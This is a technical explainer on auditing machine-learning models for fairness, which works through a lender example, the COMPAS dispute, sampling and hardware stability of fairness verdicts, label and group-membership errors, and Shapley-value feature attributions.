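By default, Aequitas uses the largest group as the reference, but users can name another group or choose the one with the lowest value on the measure. The last option suits error rates, where lower is better. With approval rates, it makes group B the reference and gives group A a ratio of 1.67, so Aequitas labels group A "unfair" even though that group is approved for loans more often.

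Aequitas is the only one of the three that issues a verdict by default, applying the 0.8 to 1.25 range to every measure, as Watkins and colleagues complained. In *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018), the whole attribute fails if any one group fails a measure. Users of the web version enter the 0.8 limit as a permitted shortfall of 20%, according to Aequitas' *Understanding Output*. Under the formula given there, a user who entered 80% out of habit would accept any ratio from 0.2 to 5, and the lender's model would pass everything.

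An acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.25 gives the same result whichever group's rate is the numerator, because 1.25 is 1 / 0.8. Holistic AI's documentation uses 0.8 to 1.2 instead, so a ratio of 0.82 passes but fails when the groups are swapped and it becomes 1.22. The same page gives a formula for the "success rate" that calculates predictive value. A team that copied it would calculate the lender's approval ratio as 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0, which indicates parity, instead of 0.6.

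The same metric name can also mean different things in different toolkits. AIF360 and Fairlearn both use "statistical parity" for equal selection rates. Aequitas calls this "Impact Parity" and uses "Statistical Parity" to compare the groups' shares of all approved applicants. If a lender approved half of group A's 1,000 applicants and half of group B's 100, the selection rates would be equal. But group A would receive 500 loans and group B 50, a ratio of 0.1, so the model would fail Aequitas's Statistical Parity test.

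Ratios and differences can also disagree when the rates are small. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01, which differ by only 0.01 although one is twice the other. They prefer ratios as a default. But ratios of error rates, like ratios of approval rates, depend on which outcome is counted. The lender approves 20% of group A's defaulters and 8.6% of group B's, a ratio of 0.43, which fails Aequitas's test. It refuses the other 80% and 91.4%, a ratio of 1.14, which passes.

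The safest practice is to publish the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for every group. Readers can then calculate any measure based on those counts without having to guess how a library defines it.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender's model has equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, yet unequal false positive rates. This isn't a defect that better programming could remove. Chouldechova showed that the rates are tied together by an equation:

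FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here *p* is the group's base rate. The equation can be derived by counting applicants. In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* would repay, and the model approves TPR × *pN* of them. For each repayer it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV) / PPV defaulters. If PPV is 0.8, that is 0.2 / 0.8, or one defaulter for every four repayers. The number of approved defaulters is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing this by the total number of defaulters in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

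The lender's figures fit:

- Group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.200
- Group B: 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086

The two lines differ only in the first term, which depends solely on the base rate. If two groups have different base rates, a model with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never approves a defaulter, in which case both false positive rates are zero.

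The lender could close the gap in false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. It could approve 80 more of group B's defaulters, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 0.2. The predictive value for group B would then drop from 0.80 to 0.63, and 80 more people would have loans they can't repay. Alternatively, it could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.086 while holding the predictive value at 0.8. It would then approve only about 171 of group A's 500 repayers instead of 400, so about 229 reliable borrowers would lose their loans with no benefit to group B.

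The equation rules out exact equality, but a release gate requires only that the gap be within the tolerance, which a more accurate model can achieve. If the predictive value were 0.9 in both groups and the true positive rate stayed at 0.8, the false positive rates would be 0.089 and 0.038, and the gap of 0.051 would pass. The lender should therefore find out whether better data would reduce the conflict before choosing which measure to sacrifice.

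### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Here a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive is a defendant rated high-risk who does not reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, and among those who did, it rated black defendants low-risk about half as often. Northpointe replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were also calibrated.

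Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed all of these findings. ProPublica had counted scores above 4 as high-risk. Some critics thought 7 was a fairer cutoff, but the error rates were unequal at that cutoff too. The two sides were measuring different things and, as Bellamy and colleagues put it when they introduced AIF360, disagreed about which metric was right.

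The base rates explain why both could be correct. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the first term of the equation is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. Even if predictive value and true positive rate had been equal across the groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual disparity was larger because COMPAS also correctly flagged a higher share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

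Chouldechova describes a related proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that covers scores without any threshold. They showed that if a score is calibrated, the two groups' average scores can't match both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. Like the equation, this applies when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Moving the threshold therefore does not remove the conflict.

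None of this settles whether courts should use COMPAS. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and works out how unequal error rates would affect people if everyone rated high-risk received the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. On average, black non-reoffenders would serve longer than white non-reoffenders by the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences were two years apart and the gap were 20 percentage points, that would be almost five extra months.

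### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

The philosophical argument that a gap in false positive rates between groups need not be unfair is that an applicant can reasonably ask a lender only to judge her on the evidence available when she applies, by the same standard as everyone else. Nobody knows at that point whether she will default, so she can't ask the lender to act on it, but false positive rates are calculated by grouping applicants according to that later outcome.

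Suppose applicants come in only two kinds, steady ones with an 80% chance of repaying and shaky ones with a 20% chance. The model correctly identifies each kind, approves every steady applicant and refuses every shaky one. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are steady in group A and 300 in group B. The model then approves 100 of group A's 500 defaulters and 60 of group B's 620, so the false positive rates are 0.200 and 0.097. The gap of 0.103 exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the model fails the check, even though no applicant's decision would change if they belonged to the other group. The rates differ because group A has more steady applicants, so a larger share of its defaulters are steady applicants who happened to default.

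A group's false positive rate can also change without any change in how the lender treats anyone. Suppose that, with the original model, an advertising campaign brings in 500 more applicants from group A, all of whom would default and all of whom the model refuses. Group A's false positive rate falls from 100 / 500 to 100 / 1,000. The gap with group B drops to 0.014, and a model that failed equalized odds now passes, although the lender seems no fairer.

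This argument is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of unfairness, but it assumes that the evidence is equally good for both groups and that the recorded outcomes are accurate. The second assumption is doubtful for crime. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, they will catch more of the people who reoffend there, and the recorded base rate will be too high. Fairlearn's guide raises this problem for predictive policing. The problem affects Northpointe's defence as much as ProPublica's charge, because predictive value depends on the same records.

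The first assumption can fail in lending. Suppose the lender collects detailed financial histories for group A but knows nothing about individuals in group B, and gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3. The score is calibrated for group B, since 30% of them repay, but at a threshold of 0.6 the lender refuses all 300 of the group's reliable borrowers. This problem would show up in group B's true positive rate, which falls to zero, but not in a calibration check. An applicant in group B could fairly complain that the lender had made no effort to learn about her finances.

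The lender should therefore treat an unequal false positive rate as a reason to investigate. It should check whether applicants with the same score repay equally often in both groups, and whether its data distinguish good borrowers from bad ones as well in group B as in group A. If both are true, the gap probably reflects a different mix of applicants in each group.

How much a gap matters also depends on what a false positive does to someone. A defendant may go to prison. A borrower receives a loan and defaults on it, which could help them or do them serious harm. In other cases, a false positive does almost no harm. Saleiro and colleagues used Aequitas to audit a model for a large US city that wanted to offer preventative help to the 150 people, out of about 400,000, most likely to return to the criminal justice system. Offering help to someone who didn't need it would not hurt them, so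 the team ignored false positives and focused on people the model missed.

The false negative rate, the usual measure of missed cases, was not useful here. Picking people at random would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies that roughly 17,600 of the 400,000 would return, so any model with only 150 places to fill would miss over 99% of them. The team instead compared the false omission rate, the share of people not selected who did return. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6, which is well outside Aequitas's limits. But the city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in the system, was more biased on the same measure and less accurate. Of the people it picked, 43% returned, compared with 73% for the model.

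## Checking whether a fairness verdict is stable

Even after the lender has settled on a model, a threshold and a measure, the verdict can change if the test records happen to cover different people, if someone groups those people differently, or if the model moves to other hardware. The verdict can also be wrong if the records misstate who repaid or who belongs to which group.

### Sampling error

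Test records are a sample of the people who might have applied. If a group's test data contain 30 repayers and the model approves 24 of them, the true positive rate is 0.8. The standard error, which measures how much that rate typically varies from one sample to another, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 0.073. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate, from 0.66 to 0.94.

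A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate, because both rates contribute error. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ calculated from *n*₁ and *n*₂ people:

Standard error of the gap = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

The lender's model approved 20% of group A's 500 defaulters and 8.6% of group B's 700, a gap of 0.114 with a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.16. The model failed equalized odds, but the interval includes the tolerance of 0.1, so it could easily have passed with another sample of applicants. Its equal opportunity pass is much less likely to change, because the difference of zero has an interval from −0.06 to 0.06, which is within the tolerance. Since four times the data only halves the interval, the lender would need about eight times as many applicants to tell a gap of 0.114 from one of 0.1.

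The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a group has five repayers and the model approves all five, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies complete certainty. Yet a model that approved each repayer with probability one half would also approve all five in one sample out of 32.

When an interval includes the tolerance, somebody has to decide where the burden of proof lies. The lender could release the model unless the data show that the gap exceeds 0.1, or block it unless they show that the gap is smaller. With such an interval, the lender would release the model under the first rule and block it under the second. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop separate tests for formal findings and for early warnings. For a formal finding, where a false accusation is serious, they declare a violation only if a lower bound on the gap exceeds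 the tolerance. In large samples, this keeps the chance of a false declaration at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, and the chance reaches that level only when the true gap exactly equals the tolerance. Their early-warning tests are more likely to flag a gap near the tolerance, but they also raise more false alarms.

By the simple formula, the lender's 95% lower bound is 0.08. That is good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap exceeds 0.1.

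Blocking a model's release only when a test proves a violation is a poor rule, because a smaller test sample gives a wider interval and makes it easier to pass. A lender could get almost any model through by testing it on very few people. If the lender must instead show that the gap is within the tolerance, it has a reason to collect more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports experiments in which fairness measures built on hypothesis tests encouraged data collection in this way.

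### Many groups at once

A lender that divides applicants by sex, five age bands and two regions has 20 groups. If the model treats them all alike and the lender tests each one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

Taking the largest gap between any two groups causes a similar problem. Suppose ten groups each have 30 repayers and the same true rate of 0.8. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will be about 0.22 above the lowest on average. With 500 repayers in each group, the average gap falls to about 0.06. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the highest-minus-lowest gap Fairlearn uses.

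Testers often use the bootstrap to get an interval for such a summary. They draw a new sample at random from the test records, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works badly for a highest-minus-lowest gap because each redrawn sample adds more noise to a figure that noise has already inflated. Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals miss the true value far more often than they should.

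They propose reporting the variance of the groups' rates, because its inflation can be calculated and subtracted, once for the original sample and once for the resampling. On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant disparities and the corrected one did not. Some combinations of race and gender in that dataset contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

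The bluntest way to allow for many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowance for error among them. With 20 groups, every interval becomes about half as wide again. This is often wider than necessary, because groups such as "women" and "women under 25" share members and their errors tend to move together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take account of the overlap by bootstrapping all the groups at once:

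1. Draw a new sample from the test records.
2. For each group, calculate how far its disparity has moved from the original figure, on a scale that allows for the group's size.
3. Keep only the largest of these movements.
4. Repeat several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the largest movements fall below.

That value sets the margin of error for every group. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at the same time. Without the scaling in the second step, the smallest group's noise would give every group the same huge margin. The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations with 100 records, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held in only about 82% to 84% of trials.

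Cherian and Candès allow more errors when flagging a group for investigation than when certifying that a model performs well for it. Investigating a false flag takes someone an afternoon, while a false certificate may let harm continue. They limit the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%.

An audit of COMPAS tested groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above the average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the high rates were concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed. But an unflagged group may have had too few members for the test to detect a problem.

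### One model, 28 evaluations

Reasonable people can evaluate the same model on the same measure in different ways. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, tested how much this matters, using models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They combined nine design choices in every possible way, which gave 61,440 models, and evaluated each model in 28 ways, always using Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1. They compared racial groups separately or merged them into a majority and a minority, kept or excluded certain groups, and used either all the test records or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only.

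For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 results differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, they were 1 and 0. Someone free to choose the evaluation could therefore make nearly any of these models look very fair or very unfair, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

Most fairness results are probably not this unstable. Fairlearn compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so one tiny group can set the result, and the smallest of the study's nine racial groups had only 0.01% of the data. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, report 138,554 records in their version of the same dataset. At that size, 0.01% is about 14 people, and only some of them would be in the test data. If only two of the group's members in the test data lacked public insurance, its false positive rate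 could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The lender could have the same experience. Suppose its test data also include a group D with five applicants, of whom three repay and two default, and the model approves two of the repayers and both defaulters. Group D's false positive rate is 1.0, and the results depend on what the lender does with it:

| Treatment of group D | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|
| Compare it separately | 0.914 |
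| Merge it with group B | 0.112 |
| Leave it out | 0.114 |

The figure of 0.914 is almost useless for predicting how the model would treat the next hundred applicants from group D. Merging or dropping the group gives a steadier number, but then nobody would notice if the model treated its members badly. Simson and colleagues found that merging minorities could consistently hide such treatment.

Of the study's nine design choices, how to divide the records between training and testing had the most influence, accounting for about 37% of the variation between models. Small groups may also explain this odd result, because the fairness figure could depend on which few members of a tiny group ended up in the test data.

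The study covers one task, and Simson and colleagues don't claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere. They advise evaluating a finished model in several ways and publishing all the results, which takes little extra work because the model doesn't have to be retrained. The lender should also publish the number of people behind each rate, so that readers can spot groups like D.

### The same model under different arithmetic

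Even with the records and groups fixed, two computers can calculate different scores for the same applicant, because different chips and software round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If an applicant scores 0.6000001 on one machine and 0.5999999 on another, then with a threshold of 0.6, she gets a loan only on the first.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the trained model, test records, threshold and audit code fixed, and changed how the computer ran the model. Their study had two tiers. In Tier 1, the model file stayed identical and only the arithmetic changed, for example from standard 32-bit numbers (FP32) to TF32, a faster format that rounds more coarsely. Tier 2 covered the cheaper configurations that companies commonly use for large models, such as FP8, which stores numbers in 8 bits. These configurations can also round the model's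 parameters and use different software, so arithmetic alone may not explain a changed result.

The records came from four public datasets on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. The language models took each record as text and returned one of two answers.

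Tier 1 had little effect. TF32 changed about 40 of the 4B model's 204,204 decisions on each of two Nvidia chips, but only about 22 changed on both. No verdict changed under the tests Zhang and Chu had specified in advance. When they weighted the census records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just past their tolerance of 0.05. Decisions from logistic regression and the trees never changed in Tier 1.

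Tier 2 changed more. The clearest case was the 24B model's prediction of who had a job, compared between men and women. The last column of the table shows what happens if FP8 selects the same number of people as the FP32 reference:

| | FP32 reference | FP8 | FP8, same number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.0567 (fail) | 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0541 (fail) |
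| Equalized odds difference | 0.0515 (fail) | 0.0394 (pass) | 0.0481 (pass) |

FP8 raised 84% of the scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold: more people passed, and women's selection rate rose by more than men's. When the number of people selected is held constant, the model no longer passes the demographic parity check, and the change in equalized odds is too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and Chu conclude that the audit result depends on the configuration, and that they have not shown FP8 to be fairer.

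No configuration in either tier changed a four-fifths verdict. Tier 2 changed eight pass-fail verdicts at the 0.05 tolerance, and in every case the reference result's sampling interval included 0.05. For the FP32 reference in the table, the intervals were 0.043 to 0.070 for demographic parity and 0.033 to 0.070 for equalized odds. Of the 80 pass-fail verdicts at the study's fixed thresholds, 22 had intervals that included the tolerance, including all eight that changed.

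A lender that had calculated intervals would therefore have known that these verdicts were unstable before anyone changed the hardware. But Zhang and Chu thought of this comparison only after seeing most of the results, and the rule failed in one case when they tried another threshold. FP8 passed that audit even though the reference interval, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the tolerance.

#### A protocol for reporting stability

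Zhang and Chu propose a protocol with six steps:

1. Before scoring, the auditor lists the acceptable hardware and software configurations, the groups, any weights, the tests and the claim.
2. On each run, the auditor confirms which settings are actually in use and compares a sample calculation with a high-precision answer.
3. The auditor scores the unchanged model at least twice under every configuration.
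4. The auditor counts the changed decisions and reports each fairness statistic's range across all the runs, called its stability interval, alongside its sampling interval.
5. The auditor records whether each verdict is the same in every run and, separately, whether the sampling interval for the gap or ratio excludes the limit.
6. If a verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor either audits the one that the organisation will deploy or narrows the list, and reports which.

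The auditor draws up the list of configurations because a company that chose its own could pick one under which its model passes. The two intervals also need to stay separate, because a measured gap of 0.114 might be identical on every machine and still come from too few applicants to establish whether the true gap exceeds 0.1.

For the 4B model, a million decisions cost about $42 in strict FP32 and $12 in FP8, so most lenders could afford the extra runs. Verification is harder, because an outside auditor currently can't confirm what arithmetic a model uses if a supplier hosts it. Zhang and Chu also fell short of their own standard, since they didn't record the versions of some low-level software libraries for any of their runs.

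The protocol requires a minimum group size. Zhang and Chu left out groups with fewer than 100 test records, and calculated error rates only where a group had at least 30 people with each true outcome. These minimums keep a group of five from determining the result, but a rate based on 30 people can still have a margin of error of ±0.14. The lender should list any groups it leaves out, with their raw counts, and say that it has no verdict for them.

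### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Sampling intervals don't account for errors in the records. Suppose the lender's system wrongly records 10% of group B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because payments from one bank arrive late. That affects 24 of the 240 repayers the model approved and 6 of the 60 it refused. Group B now appears to have 730 defaulters, 84 of them approved, so its false positive rate rises from 0.086 to 0.115. The gap with group A shrinks from 0.114 to 0.085, and the model now passes equalized odds. Collecting more data with the same error would narrow the interval around the wrong figure without correcting it.

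Adebayo and colleagues studied label errors by randomly flipping up to 30% of test labels without changing the model. They focused on calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset they tried. On one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed it by at least 20%.

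Real errors may also be more common in one group than another. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) concerns models that outline objects in images, where the labels are outlines drawn for training and testing. In one dataset, the estimated label error rate was 13.9% for one group and 27.2% for the other. The method looks for labels that conflict with patterns in the rest of the data, so it can miss errors that are too widespread to stand out. The paper presents its figures as signs of possible bias, which a small set of carefully checked labels can confirm. The lender could similarly check a few hundred repayment histories by hand, equal numbers from each group.

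### Missing or inferred group membership

Many organisations don't know which group people belong to. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators and companies often infer it from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, but 0.1% of all group A members and 0.4% of all group B members live in her neighbourhood. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, giving 0.0006 for A and 0.0016 for B. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 0.0016 / (0.0006 + 0.0016), or 73%. An auditor who puts everyone like her in group B will misclassify 27% of them.

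Such mistakes mix the groups. The lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60. If the auditor mislabels a random 30% of each group as the other, the apparent approval rates are 44% and 36%, a ratio of 0.82, and the model passes the four-fifths rule.

Real mistakes in inferring group membership are not random, and they can also make a gap look larger. If the method misses members of group B who live in wealthy, mixed neighbourhoods, the people it places in group B will be poorer than the group as a whole, and a lender will probably approve fewer of them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared inferred race with North Carolina voters' self-reported race, using car-insurance prices by postal area. The errors varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions, and the estimated disparities could be too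 small or too large even when overall accuracy in inferring race was high.

An auditor can count the applicant above as 73% of a person in group B and 27% of one in group A, rather than assigning them to a single group. LinkedIn's fairness-measurement system uses probabilities in this way for six racial and ethnic categories. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes the system, acknowledges that errors in the probabilities can affect the measured gaps, and leaves improving their calibration for LinkedIn's members to future work. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) suggests recalculating the gap under a range of assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. The probabilities may be least accurate for the smallest groups, where the range of possible gaps could be too wide to be useful.

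Toolkit users have often handled missing data by deleting incomplete records. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, found that AIF360, Aequitas and other libraries of the time either dropped these records or were designed on the assumption that users had already removed them. In the three datasets they examined, the gaps were not random, and outcomes were usually more equal between groups among the incomplete records than among the complete ones, so deleting the incomplete records would tend to exaggerate the disparity.

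Missing group labels can also affect which model an organisation chooses. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran audits that each compared five ways of training or correcting a model and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels during training and correction changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The comparison between these figures is loose because the reruns also drew different records. Tomar also kept the full labels for measuring the results, so the experiment doesn't show how missing labels distort the measured gap. It does show why an auditor who reports that a recommendation changed should also report how often it changes in an ordinary rerun.

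## Computing feature attributions

A fairness check can show that the lender's model gives one group lower scores, but not which facts on the application form lower them. Feature attributions can identify those facts by dividing the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the input features. The common methods divide it differently, so one method can give a feature a large value and another can give it zero, even when both are calculated correctly.

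### Shapley values

Most of the theory comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The extra profit an employee brings depends on who is already there. Her Shapley value is the average of that extra profit over every order in which the employees could arrive.

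For a model, features take the place of employees, and the profit becomes the model's output when only some features are known. The rule that supplies this output is the value function, written *v*. Suppose the lender's model used only missed payments and income, and gave one applicant a score of 0.20:

| Features known | Value function |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 |
| Missed payments only | 0.40 |
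| Income only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If missed payments come first, they lower the score by 0.20, and income then lowers it by another 0.20. If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10 and missed payments lower it by 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives −0.25 for missed payments and −0.15 for income.

With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets *S* of: |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

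Here *S* is any set of features that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is its size. The square brackets contain the change from adding *i* to that set. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* contains one feature, and 1/3 when *S* contains both of the others.

The contributions always add up to the model's output minus the reference, which is usually the average output. Here −0.25 and −0.15 add up to −0.40, which equals 0.20 − 0.60. The totals match because every ordering starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.20.

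Shapley proved that only one rule has this property and three others: two features that always make the same difference as each other get equal credit, features that never make a difference get none, and the credit for two games combined is the sum of the credit for each. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for model explanations. Both proofs assume a fixed value function, so neither helps a tester choose one.

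The sum also holds only for the complete application. In the table, ignoring the missed payments brings the score to 0.50, not the 0.45 the lender might expect from adding 0.25. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor whose software recommends four units of insulin and attributes one, one and two units to three test results. Without the third result, the software might recommend three units, although the attributions imply two. The paper proves that no method can always avoid such mismatches while keeping its explanations simple and exact.

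### Interventional and conditional value functions

Most models need a value in every field, so the lender can't calculate *v* by leaving income blank. It has to fill the gap with something. The simplest choice is a single reference value, called a baseline. The two most common choices average over many values:

- **Interventional:** fill the unknown fields with values from other people's records, whatever the known fields contain, and average the outputs. Some papers call this "marginal".
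- **Conditional:** average the outputs only over values that fit the known fields. If the applicant is known to have a high income, use the debts of people with high incomes. Some papers call this "observational".

The two agree when the features are independent of each other. When they aren't, the results can differ completely. For example, a model's score might be the applicant's postcode, coded 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. A protected attribute in the same records always matches the postcode, because the two groups live in separate areas. The applicant has a 1 in both fields.

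| Features known | Interventional *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional function, fixing the attribute does not change the distribution of the postcode, so the average output stays at 0.5. Fixing the postcode raises the output by 0.5 whether it is fixed before or after the attribute, and fixing the attribute never changes the output. The postcode therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 and the attribute gets 0.

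Under the conditional function, an attribute of 1 means that the postcode must also be 1. Whichever feature comes first raises the output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. Both pairs of numbers add up to 0.5, the applicant's score minus the average score.

The interventional result describes how the program uses its inputs. Changing the attribute field but not the postcode would leave the score the same, so an auditor can conclude that the model doesn't use the attribute field. She would be wrong to conclude that the model treats the groups alike, because everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 0.

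The conditional result describes how well the attribute predicts the score, and here an applicant's group alone predicts it perfectly. An auditor can conclude that scores follow group membership, but not that the model uses the attribute or that deleting the field would help, since deleting it would change nobody's score.

The value 0.25 also does not measure how strongly the score depends on the group. If the records contained a third exact copy, such as the applicant's school district, each of the three would get 0.17, even though the scores would not change. A demographic parity check is more direct because it shows the largest possible gap between the groups. The interventional attribution then shows that the gap comes through postcode.

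#### Which one to use

The postcode arithmetic comes from an example with unnamed variables in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019). They argue that the interventional function is correct because a program's inputs cause its output, and an explanation should measure what happens when those inputs change. This requires no theory of what causes what outside the computer. In their view, an attribution that credits an unused feature has failed.

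The main objection to the interventional function is that it runs the model on people who can't exist. In the example, it combines postcode 1 with attribute 0. For the lender, it might combine an age of 25 with 30 years in the current job. The training data contained no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary, but those scores still affect the attribution.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they test this on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed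 the observational one.

That outcome was close to guaranteed. The model was linear on the scale they measured, and for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average, which is exactly the change from setting the feature to the average. The experiment illustrates the difference well, but it couldn't have favoured the conditional version.

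The second task was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking found more of the right genes. The model tended to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes, so a gene it ignored could still be a cause. A biologist would want to know about that gene even though the model doesn't use it.

The lender wants to know what its model does, so the interventional function is the better default, provided the lender also compares scores between groups. The conditional function is also useful because it can assign credit to a feature that the model never receives. When Chen, Janizek and their co-authors left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, it still received credit because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. A lender could look for hidden dependence on ethnicity in the same way, though the researchers point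 out that ordinary correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for a missing feature.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Almost nobody else in the data has exactly that height, so there is hardly anyone to average over. Analysts can use people of similar height or train a second model to fill in the missing values, but they then have to trust a definition of "similar" or the second model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also finds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

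"SHAP values" in a report may be either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which produces the interventional version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while the SHAP library mostly computes the interventional one.

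### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP do the calculation

An exact calculation requires evaluating the value function for every combination of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 combinations, and each evaluation requires an average over many records.

KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by sampling combinations and fitting a regression. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain any kind of model:

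1. Choose a combination of features to keep from the applicant's record.
2. Fill the other fields from each row of the background data, run the model on every resulting record, and average the outputs.
3. Repeat for many combinations.
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts these averages from which features were kept. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The regression gives some combinations more weight than others. A combination that keeps *k* of *d* features has this weight:

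Weight = (*d* − 1) / ( C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*) )

C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. With four features, a combination that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight because they isolate the effect of a single feature. If *k* is 0 or *d*, the weight is infinite, so the software forces the equation to match the model's outputs for the empty and full combinations exactly, which makes the contributions add up to the difference between those outputs.

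Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every possible combination, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If only a sample of combinations is used, the coefficients are estimates and can change from one run to the next.

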